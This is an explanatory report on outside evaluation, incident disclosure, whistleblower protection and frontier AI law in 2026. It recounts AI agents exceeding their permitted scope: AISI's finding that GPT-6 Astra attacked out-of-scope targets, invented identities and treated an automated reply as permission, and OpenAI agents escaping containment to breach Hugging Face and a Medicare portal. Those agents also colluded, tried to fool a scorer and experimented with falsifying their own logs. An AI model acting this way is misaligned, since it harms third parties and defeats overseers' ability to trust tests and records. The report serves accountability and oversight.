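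Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators the information and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. This is a sensible compromise if the evaluators can also publish enough evidence for others to judge those conclusions. In METR's review of Anthropic's pace of development, redactions largely prevented that.

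Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. METR is in the highest tier and SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the current review. A probationary period may be reasonable for a new partner, but it also lets the company see how critical an evaluator is before giving it more freedom.

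OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, each with a particular job:

- Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and will separately test the company's monitoring.
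- Transluce, an AI research nonprofit, will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes, so this is closer to consultancy than to an audit.

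OpenAI will give Apollo training data, code and intermediate versions of models. It may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical feasibility reasons, but has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

The rules about talking to staff are much tighter. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages either. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to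 speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. If Apollo finds a log that proves this, it can report the lapse, subject to redaction. If it finds no log and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it may also exclude some true accounts.

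Employees may be reluctant to talk anyway. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes their account.

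Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and its choice of partners but argues that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, since employees don't normally need permission to talk to their colleagues. METR's position at Anthropic looks like assurance level 2, or slightly beyond it. OpenAI's assessors may reach a similar depth on the questions they have agreed to study, but those cover only part of what the company does. Neither company has given anyone the authority to examine whatever they like, which level 3 would require.

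### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

One of AISI's findings shows both the value of outside testing and how easily the results can be misread. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI put the model through simulated security exercises to see whether it would keep to the permitted targets. In 29.2% of runs, it completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against targets outside the exercise. The figure was 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

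Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, so unclear instructions do not fully explain the attacks.

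The result is good evidence that Astra, without its cyber classifiers, was more willing than its predecessors to overstep its limits in this kind of situation. It did so at more than four times the rate of GPT-5.6 Sol. This result counts against any general claim that each new model behaves better than the last.

The 29% figure comes from a test with the classifiers off, so it doesn't show how often the product on sale would attack something. OpenAI's standard safeguards should block this behaviour, although the test can't show how often they would succeed, and most customers never give the model a job like the one in the exercise. The figure matters more where the safeguards are weaker or absent, as they may be inside the company, or if someone finds a way round them. AISI thought it might also be necessary to isolate the model from other systems and monitor it.

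AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation. Astra may have detected signs that it was in a simulation, which could have raised or lowered the rate. It might have behaved better to pass the test, or worse because an attack on imaginary people does no harm. After reading the transcripts and considering earlier incidents, AISI concluded only that it was "possible" the model would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

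OpenAI, by contrast, reported in its safety overview that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. Both findings could be true, because the settings were different, but someone who had read only OpenAI's results would have thought that the newer model was generally better behaved. On September 9, OpenAI did add a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. AISI published its result on September 28, 25 days after the card first appeared, so early customers had to decide without it whether to trust the model.

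In December, AISI published results from a test in which it instructed models to break into a well-defended simulated company network. This measured their ability rather than their willingness to overstep limits. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The safeguards were again off, the network had no human defenders, and a mistake in its router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI disclosed these limitations, so readers can take them into account.

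### Who picks and pays the examiner?

One objection to private evaluators is that the companies choose them and sometimes pay them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two firms also run a joint business group that promotes Anthropic's products to other companies. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture's joint group with Anthropic seems to be the kind of business they object to.

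An evaluator that refuses fees can still have conflicts of interest. METR gets free use of AI companies' models, and acknowledges that this and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. It shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with them. Other evaluators show goodwill more openly. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the private evaluator Irregular on the model's hacking ability, thanks OpenAI for its "commitment to testing and security". The thanks may be deserved, but it would be odd for a tax inspector to thank a company in this way.

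Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluations, replies that people with the right expertise will nearly always have had some contact with the companies. That is hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations. An evaluator on friendly terms with a company can also publish awkward findings about it. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace of development, for example, was less reassuring than the company's own statement.

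Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, and investors still find audited accounts much more useful than unaudited ones. But the auditors of Enron and Wirecard missed enormous frauds, which Brundage and colleagues cite as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. The danger is probably greater in AI, because evaluators have only a handful of frontier developers to work for. Reforms after Enron reduced conflicts of interest in accounting but did not eliminate them.

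The paper borrows several remedies from finance. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving to or from a developer. Standard terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor, and an official body would be able to revoke an auditor's accreditation. From level 3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit, for example through a levy on all developers that a public body distributes.

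Finance has also long had an "expectations gap", in which the public believes an audit guarantees there was no fraud, while the auditor has promised much less. A similar gap could easily open in AI if companies advertise that outsiders have tested a model without saying what they tested or for how long.

### Can an evaluator do its job on these terms?

A developer can withdraw voluntary access at any time, so an evaluator may soften its criticism to keep that access. Some evidence suggests that criticism doesn't always end the relationship. Two months after publishing its unflattering result on Astra, AISI reported on a newer OpenAI model with the safeguards disabled. However, it is harder for a developer to refuse a government institute than a small nonprofit.

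Publicity gives the smaller bodies some protection. Apollo Research secured OpenAI's agreement that it could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Financial auditors already have rules that let them qualify their opinion or decline to give one if a client withholds important evidence, and investors take notice. An AI evaluator can do the same today, but the company will face little penalty until customers, insurers or regulators start to care. Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be.

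Tests may mislead even when evaluators have guaranteed access. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe they are unobserved. Embedded evaluators can partly avoid this problem by studying records from training and everyday internal use, where the model is doing real work. Apollo, for example, will examine whether models have attempted subversion during internal use at OpenAI. This is better evidence than a staged test, though it depends on the records being complete and on someone recognising subversion in them.

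The science of evaluating AI is also young. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that systems of several interacting agents are "a mess". AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and has shown that scores change when testers let a model use more computing power. Testing can also cause harm. AISI disclosed that during a routine evaluation in 2026 its own test agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

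Evaluators claim only that their results are worth having, not that their methods are adequate. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, considers the results among the best available evidence about the safety of AI models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. The science is immature, which matters most when evaluators report finding nothing and hardly matters in an audit of whether the company ran the tests it promised.

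## How does the public find out when a safety claim was wrong?

When a safety claim fails in a way that no tester looked for, the public usually finds out either from an employee who is willing to talk or from an incident in which a model does something its developer had said it could not or would not do.

Most of the 2026 incidents contradicted claims about containment. Developers test risky models in sandboxes, which are computer environments cut off from the internet and from the rest of the company. A claim that such tests are safe assumes that the sandbox will contain the model and that staff will notice if it doesn't.

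### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems (*Security incident disclosure*, Hugging Face, 2026). The company had detected the attack itself and reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

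On July 19 OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity on its internal systems. On July 20 staff connected this with the attack and told Hugging Face, and on July 21 OpenAI announced its role publicly. OpenAI volunteered that information, but Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server and might well have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway.

The first announcement left out most of the history. In it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which was true, although Hugging Face had found and stopped the attack about a week earlier. On August 26 OpenAI published a technical report with a much longer timeline:

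- In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes in a shared internal system, and some reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around May 26.
- On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a security test but advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared system. They took it offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed on July 7.
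- On July 8 agents got back onto the internet, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's production systems.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the report that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. More than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, people inside the company had evidence that containment was failing. Outsiders learned of it in August because OpenAI chose to tell them.

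### The Medicare portal

On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The government called the impact relatively minor.

OpenAI did not yet know about the Medicare breach on July 28, when it wrote that its review so far had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face attack. That may still be true, but the review was far from finished. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare,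 at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

Earlier in September, Sam Altman had met Richard Marles, then Australia's acting prime minister. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He accepted that this was a mistake.

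The government was slow too. Services Australia's staff read the email about 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach only after nine days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach publicly on September 24. Of the 97 days between the breach and the announcement, 83 passed before OpenAI's email and 14 after it.

The messages show government staff worried that OpenAI would go public before they were ready. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company had disclosed six other cases of agents misbehaving the week before, so the worry was reasonable. But the wait meant Australians learned about a breach of their own health system after officials had prepared their response.

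Albanese called OpenAI's delay unacceptable. But Kwon agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Hugging Face had detected its intruder, but Services Australia noticed nothing for almost three months.

### How long disclosure took

The other two cases have shorter public records. On July 30, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The incidents went back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests had been misconfigured. Google's case involved its Gemini model and dated from May, but Google confirmed it only in September, after a press report.

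The table counts from the date of each event. A dash marks a stage without a firm date.

| Case | Developer discovers it | Those affected learn of it | Public learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 11 | 9 days | About 2 days, through Hugging Face's own monitoring; 9 days from OpenAI | 5 days from Hugging Face, 10 from OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Medicare, June 19 | At most 54 days | 83 days | 97 days, from the prime minister |
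| Anthropic and three organisations, from April | — | — | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Google's Gemini, May | — | — | 3 to 5 months |

The Hugging Face row starts from the date OpenAI gives for the break-in to production systems. Hugging Face's log of the attack begins two days earlier, as noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) explains. The Medicare row uses Australian dates, so the wait for notice is 83 days rather than the 84 that Bot Mutiny counts.

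OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its link to the Hugging Face attack and its notice to Australia, and Anthropic voluntarily disclosed its three breaches. Only Google's confirmation followed a press report. All four disclosures came after Hugging Face had published. OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review that the Hugging Face attack had prompted, so Hugging Face's decision to speak up seems to have brought out at least one case that nobody else knew about.

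OpenAI has since become faster at detecting and reporting incidents. It now monitors models in real time during training, and it told the state government of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Kwon said the company would notify those affected even before it fully understood a case, and would support mandatory reporting. In Britain, the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was still asking the government what reporting requirements existed in a September 2026 letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance*.

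### What METR and Redwood added

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face attack. They published a joint report on the same day as OpenAI's. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and on interviews with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI had planned for two days on site but invited the team back twice, for six days in total.

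According to the report, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They knew the attack was out of bounds and unethical, but they thought it would help the group, and they were generally inclined to help their peers.

OpenAI's report described agents trying to cheat on a test by finding the solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. This is worse for anyone who relies on safety tests, because a model that steals the answers spoils one test, while models that work together to deceive a scorer could make many test results unreliable.

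In about 7% of the transcripts, the investigators also found agents experimenting with falsifying the record of their own actions. All the cases they found were small trials and easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Auditors who plan to rely on a company's logs would need to know whether the models could have altered them.

The test's design was partly at fault. Its designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way, and agents given these impossible tasks searched hardest for a way to cheat.

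*Brief independent investigation* was independent of OpenAI in some respects. It contradicts OpenAI on motive, and it states that every redaction important to its conclusions is marked. The investigators took no payment, although they used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. A commenter on the LessWrong copy went too far in arguing that nobody should call the report independent "in any sense" because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse the investigators access next time.

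The narrow scope is a bigger problem. OpenAI set the dates, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes, and the warnings in May fell outside them. The agreed questions left out OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident and any wider pattern of similar behaviour. The team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The public therefore has outside evidence about what the agents did, but only OpenAI's account of what its staff knew and when.

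The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They acknowledged that it made errors and that they could not rule out that it had misled them.

### What employees can say, and what stops them

In both OpenAI cases, some employees knew about the problem weeks before the public did. An employee who thinks their company is hiding or neglecting a danger can tell a manager, use an internal reporting channel or go to the board. Outside the company, they can go to a regulator, an embedded evaluator or a journalist. Going outside is more likely to force a response, but the employee is also more likely to lose their job.

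Two kinds of contract discourage people from speaking. A confidentiality agreement forbids them to reveal non-public information, which at an AI company includes nearly everything about an unreleased model. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism even when it reveals no secret. An engineer bound only by a confidentiality agreement could say publicly that the company rushes its safety tests, as long as they gave no inside details, but a non-disparagement agreement would forbid even that.

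Equity makes these terms much more powerful, because shares can be worth more than years of salary. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements or risk losing equity they had already earned. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity, and it released most former employees from the agreements.

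The following month thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had worked at Google DeepMind. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies for four commitments:

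- to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- to set up an anonymous way of taking concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent body
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed

Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Some companies have since made promises of this kind. Anthropic's framework of October 2024, for instance, ruled out non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. But such promises do not cover confidential information, and when OpenAI dismissed staff in October 2026, the official reason it gave was its rules on sensitive information.

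In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of technology companies signed a much larger letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to back international work on ways to control the pace of advanced AI development. Dario Amodei signed it alongside staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026). Signing a letter is much safer when a chief executive has signed it too. The letter is good evidence that worry about the pace of AI is common inside the industry, but it was a policy request and did not accuse any company of making a false claim.

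Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, so the shares were not yet his to keep. Giving up that money is a reason to think he is sincere, but he could still be wrong, and a forecast about humanity's future is much harder to check than a claim that a company skipped a test.

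### Whistleblower protection

The most directly relevant US law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Since January 2026 it has barred frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The Act's threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to directors every quarter.

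The Act protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It would probably not have protected an OpenAI engineer who learned about the Medicare breach in August and told the Australian government or a journalist. The harm was far below the catastrophic threshold, the engineer might not have had a qualifying job, and the Act doesn't cover reports to journalists or foreign governments. A report to US officials might have been safer, because an older Californian law protects employees more generally when they report suspected lawbreaking to public authorities.

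European law is broader in some respects. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors as well as employees, and in limited circumstances, such as when official channels have failed, it protects people who go public. But the directive still covers only reports of suspected breaches of the law. British law also protects workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a rule, though it sets strict conditions for going to the press.

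US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who tell regulators, Congress or their own managers about a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the danger involves nothing illegal. Companies could not make people waive these rights by contract. That would meet the main complaint in the 2024 letter, although the bill would not protect someone who went straight to a newspaper.

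### How much weight to give each source

Insiders can reveal things that no incident would, such as a skipped test or a warning that managers ignored. But people who resign in protest are probably more worried than their colleagues, and some have grievances. Those who stay are biased in the other direction, since their shares gain value if the company does well. An insider's specific, checkable facts therefore deserve more weight than their overall level of alarm, but those facts are usually confidential.

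An incident is evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The attack on Hugging Face proved that OpenAI's containment could fail, however confident its staff had been. But an incident doesn't show how often such failures happen. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and it is reviewing tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). That number will partly depend on how hard the company looks for incidents. If one developer has 50 incidents and finds 40, while another has 200 and finds 10, the second will appear to have the better record despite being more careless.

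The same problem affects reassuring results. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches of Australian government websites. This is some evidence that there were none, but how strong it is depends on how reliably the search would recognise a breach, which outsiders can't tell.

In August, 29 members of Congress wrote to OpenAI to ask how many times in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorised limits. They also asked how many of those events the company had disclosed to a government, an affected third party or the public (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

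## What do laws oblige developers to disclose and prove?

After the Hugging Face attack, members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI with little success, according to Mission Local. The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law. Most of the binding rules for frontier developers come from California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. Britain has no such statute, although a parliamentary committee has called for one.

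The three states regulate nearly the same companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first US law of its kind (Goodwin, 2025). *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Illinois uses the same two thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models from 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and has no revenue test.

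| Law | What developers must disclose | To whom | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, a report with each new model, serious incidents, risks from internal use | Framework and model reports to the public, the rest to the state | No routine check, but the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing new | Nobody | State-approved auditors, if a company hires one | None for developers | 2028 and 2029 |
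| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework, serious incidents | Framework to the public, incidents to the state | A new state office | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in SB 53, plus an audit report | As in SB 53, with the audit report going to both | An independent auditor, every year | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
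| EU AI Act | Tests, risk assessments, serious incidents | Mainly the European Commission | The Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the Act shares key definitions with SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report an incident. The Act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write regulations. According to Government Technology, the office will assess large developers and report every year. Fisher Phillips adds that, under the version agreed in December 2025, the office would charge developers fees to fund this work. The maximum penalties in the table come from the announcement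 of that agreement by Governor Kathy Hochul's office. Only the state can enforce the Act, because private citizens cannot sue under it, according to IRMI.

### Publishing and proving

A company can meet a duty to publish by posting a document, even an unconvincing one, but a duty to prove requires it to satisfy someone who can refuse approval. A drug manufacturer, for example, must convince a regulator that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. If it only had to publish, the manufacturer could start selling the medicine and post its trial results the same day.

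SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish information. When a large developer releases a new model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The law sets no level of risk at which a company must stop, and no official has to approve a release.

Besides requiring publication, the law allows a large developer to be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives some legal force to a promise that used to be voluntary. It also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models.

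Both rules have large gaps. A company writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can therefore weaken a promise it finds too expensive and comply with the weaker version. The justification doesn't have to list every change, so the company can make some changes without pointing them out. The ban on misleading statements exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If an attorney general thought a "low" risk rating was misleading, the company would hold most of the evidence.

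Outsiders may also struggle to find out whether anyone is enforcing the law. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI disputed the claim. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The largest fine would be only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and much less for the leading developers, so the prospect of a public lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent.

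### Mandatory and optional audits

Illinois comes closest among the states to requiring proof. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act.

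The auditor then reports whether the company substantially complied with its duties, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish it with redactions and a summary.

Suppose a company's framework promises four weeks of testing for biological weapons capability before each release, and the company stops after one week. A competent auditor should find this in the test logs, and the public should then learn of it. If the framework promises only "appropriate testing", the auditor has much less to check the company against. The audit checks the company against its own commitments and the Act's requirements, so it can't establish that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also doesn't directly cover the Act's separate section on incident reporting, except where the company's framework addresses the subject.

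The company still chooses and pays the auditor. To protect trade secrets or security, it may also forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes. Illinois officials receive the same redacted report as the public, and the Act gives them no clear right to see the rest.

California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026, but neither goes as far. State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, called it a "landmark law" in Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, but its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), explicitly does not require any developer to hire an auditor. It gives a state agency until January 2028 to work out how to designate expert auditors, known as independent verification organisations, and when to remove them. The auditors must report each year to the agency and the legislature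 on their methods and funding, but need not report what they found at a particular company.

SB 813 gives companies one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the company was audited to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

AB 1405 requires the state to open a register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, auditors must register before selling the audits the law covers, and members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct. Auditors will have to avoid conflicts of interest, such as negotiating for a job with a company they are auditing. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor must give its report to the company it audited. That summary mentions no duty to publish the report, so the law may produce better auditors without giving the public much information about developers.

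### Europe's reserve powers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Its Code of Practice turns these duties into more specific steps. The code is voluntary, but signing it is the easiest way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each model, and they generally commit to using outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused and has to demonstrate compliance another way.

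The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and, if necessary, order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A company can release a model without permission, but it must be able to justify that decision if the Commission asks. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a single violation in California.

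However, European citizens don't necessarily learn more than Californians. The code asks signatories to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where publication is needed to deal with the risks. The Commission must also protect trade secrets. The EU system gives a regulator much better information, but the public relies on the regulator to use it well.

### Reports that stay with the regulator

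SB 53 also requires large developers to send some safety information to the state confidentially. They must give California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center offers a confidential way to submit these summaries and incident reports. The public cannot obtain either through the state's public records law.

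State legislators might not see the incident reports or the summaries about internal use. Officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, but they don't have to. The law doesn't expressly permit them to pass on the summaries, and it requires them to limit access to staff who need to know. From January 2027 the office must publish an annual report on incidents, but the information will be anonymised and combined, so a legislator who reads that a model deceived its developer won't know which company to question.

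Some of this secrecy is justified, for example when a report describes an unrepaired security flaw. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) suggests anonymous and combined reports as one way to avoid punishing companies that look hard for problems. But Arnold and Llerena also argue that most of the burden of a report lies in producing it, so a state that keeps the report in one office with little authority wastes most of the benefit. Once a company has repaired a fault, security seems a weak reason for hiding the company's name.

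Arnold and Llerena also identify a perverse incentive. If the law sets no minimum standard for assessments and requires a company to report only those it carries out, the company can report less by assessing less. SB 53 partly has this problem because it requires a framework describing how the company assesses internal risks but lets the company decide how thorough the assessments are.

### The Hugging Face attack under each law

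Developers must report an event only if it meets the legal definition of a "critical safety incident", which has the same four categories in all three states. Three of them require actual harm, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

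Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so only the fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought it arguable that the agents had deceived OpenAI, since public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The test was meant to measure hacking skill, so it probably wasn't "designed" to produce an attack on an outside company. Increased catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to satisfy, because the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

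Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a senior official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". That answer may have been premature. Sixteen days later, investigators from METR and Redwood Research reported that some agents had experimented with falsifying records of their actions. This strengthens the case that the agents deceived their developer, though it doesn't settle whether catastrophic risk had materially increased. Arnold and Llerena object that officials need a report to answer such questions, but under the law no report is due until the questions are answered.

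If all the laws had been in force in July 2026 and the attack had clearly qualified, the deadlines would have run from July 20, when OpenAI linked the attack to its own models.

| Law | Who would have received a report | By when | What the public would have received |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | August 4 | An anonymised annual report, from January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | The new state office | July 23 | Whatever the office chose to include in its annual report |
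| Illinois SB 315 | The state's emergency agency and attorney general | July 23 | An anonymised annual report, from January 2029 |
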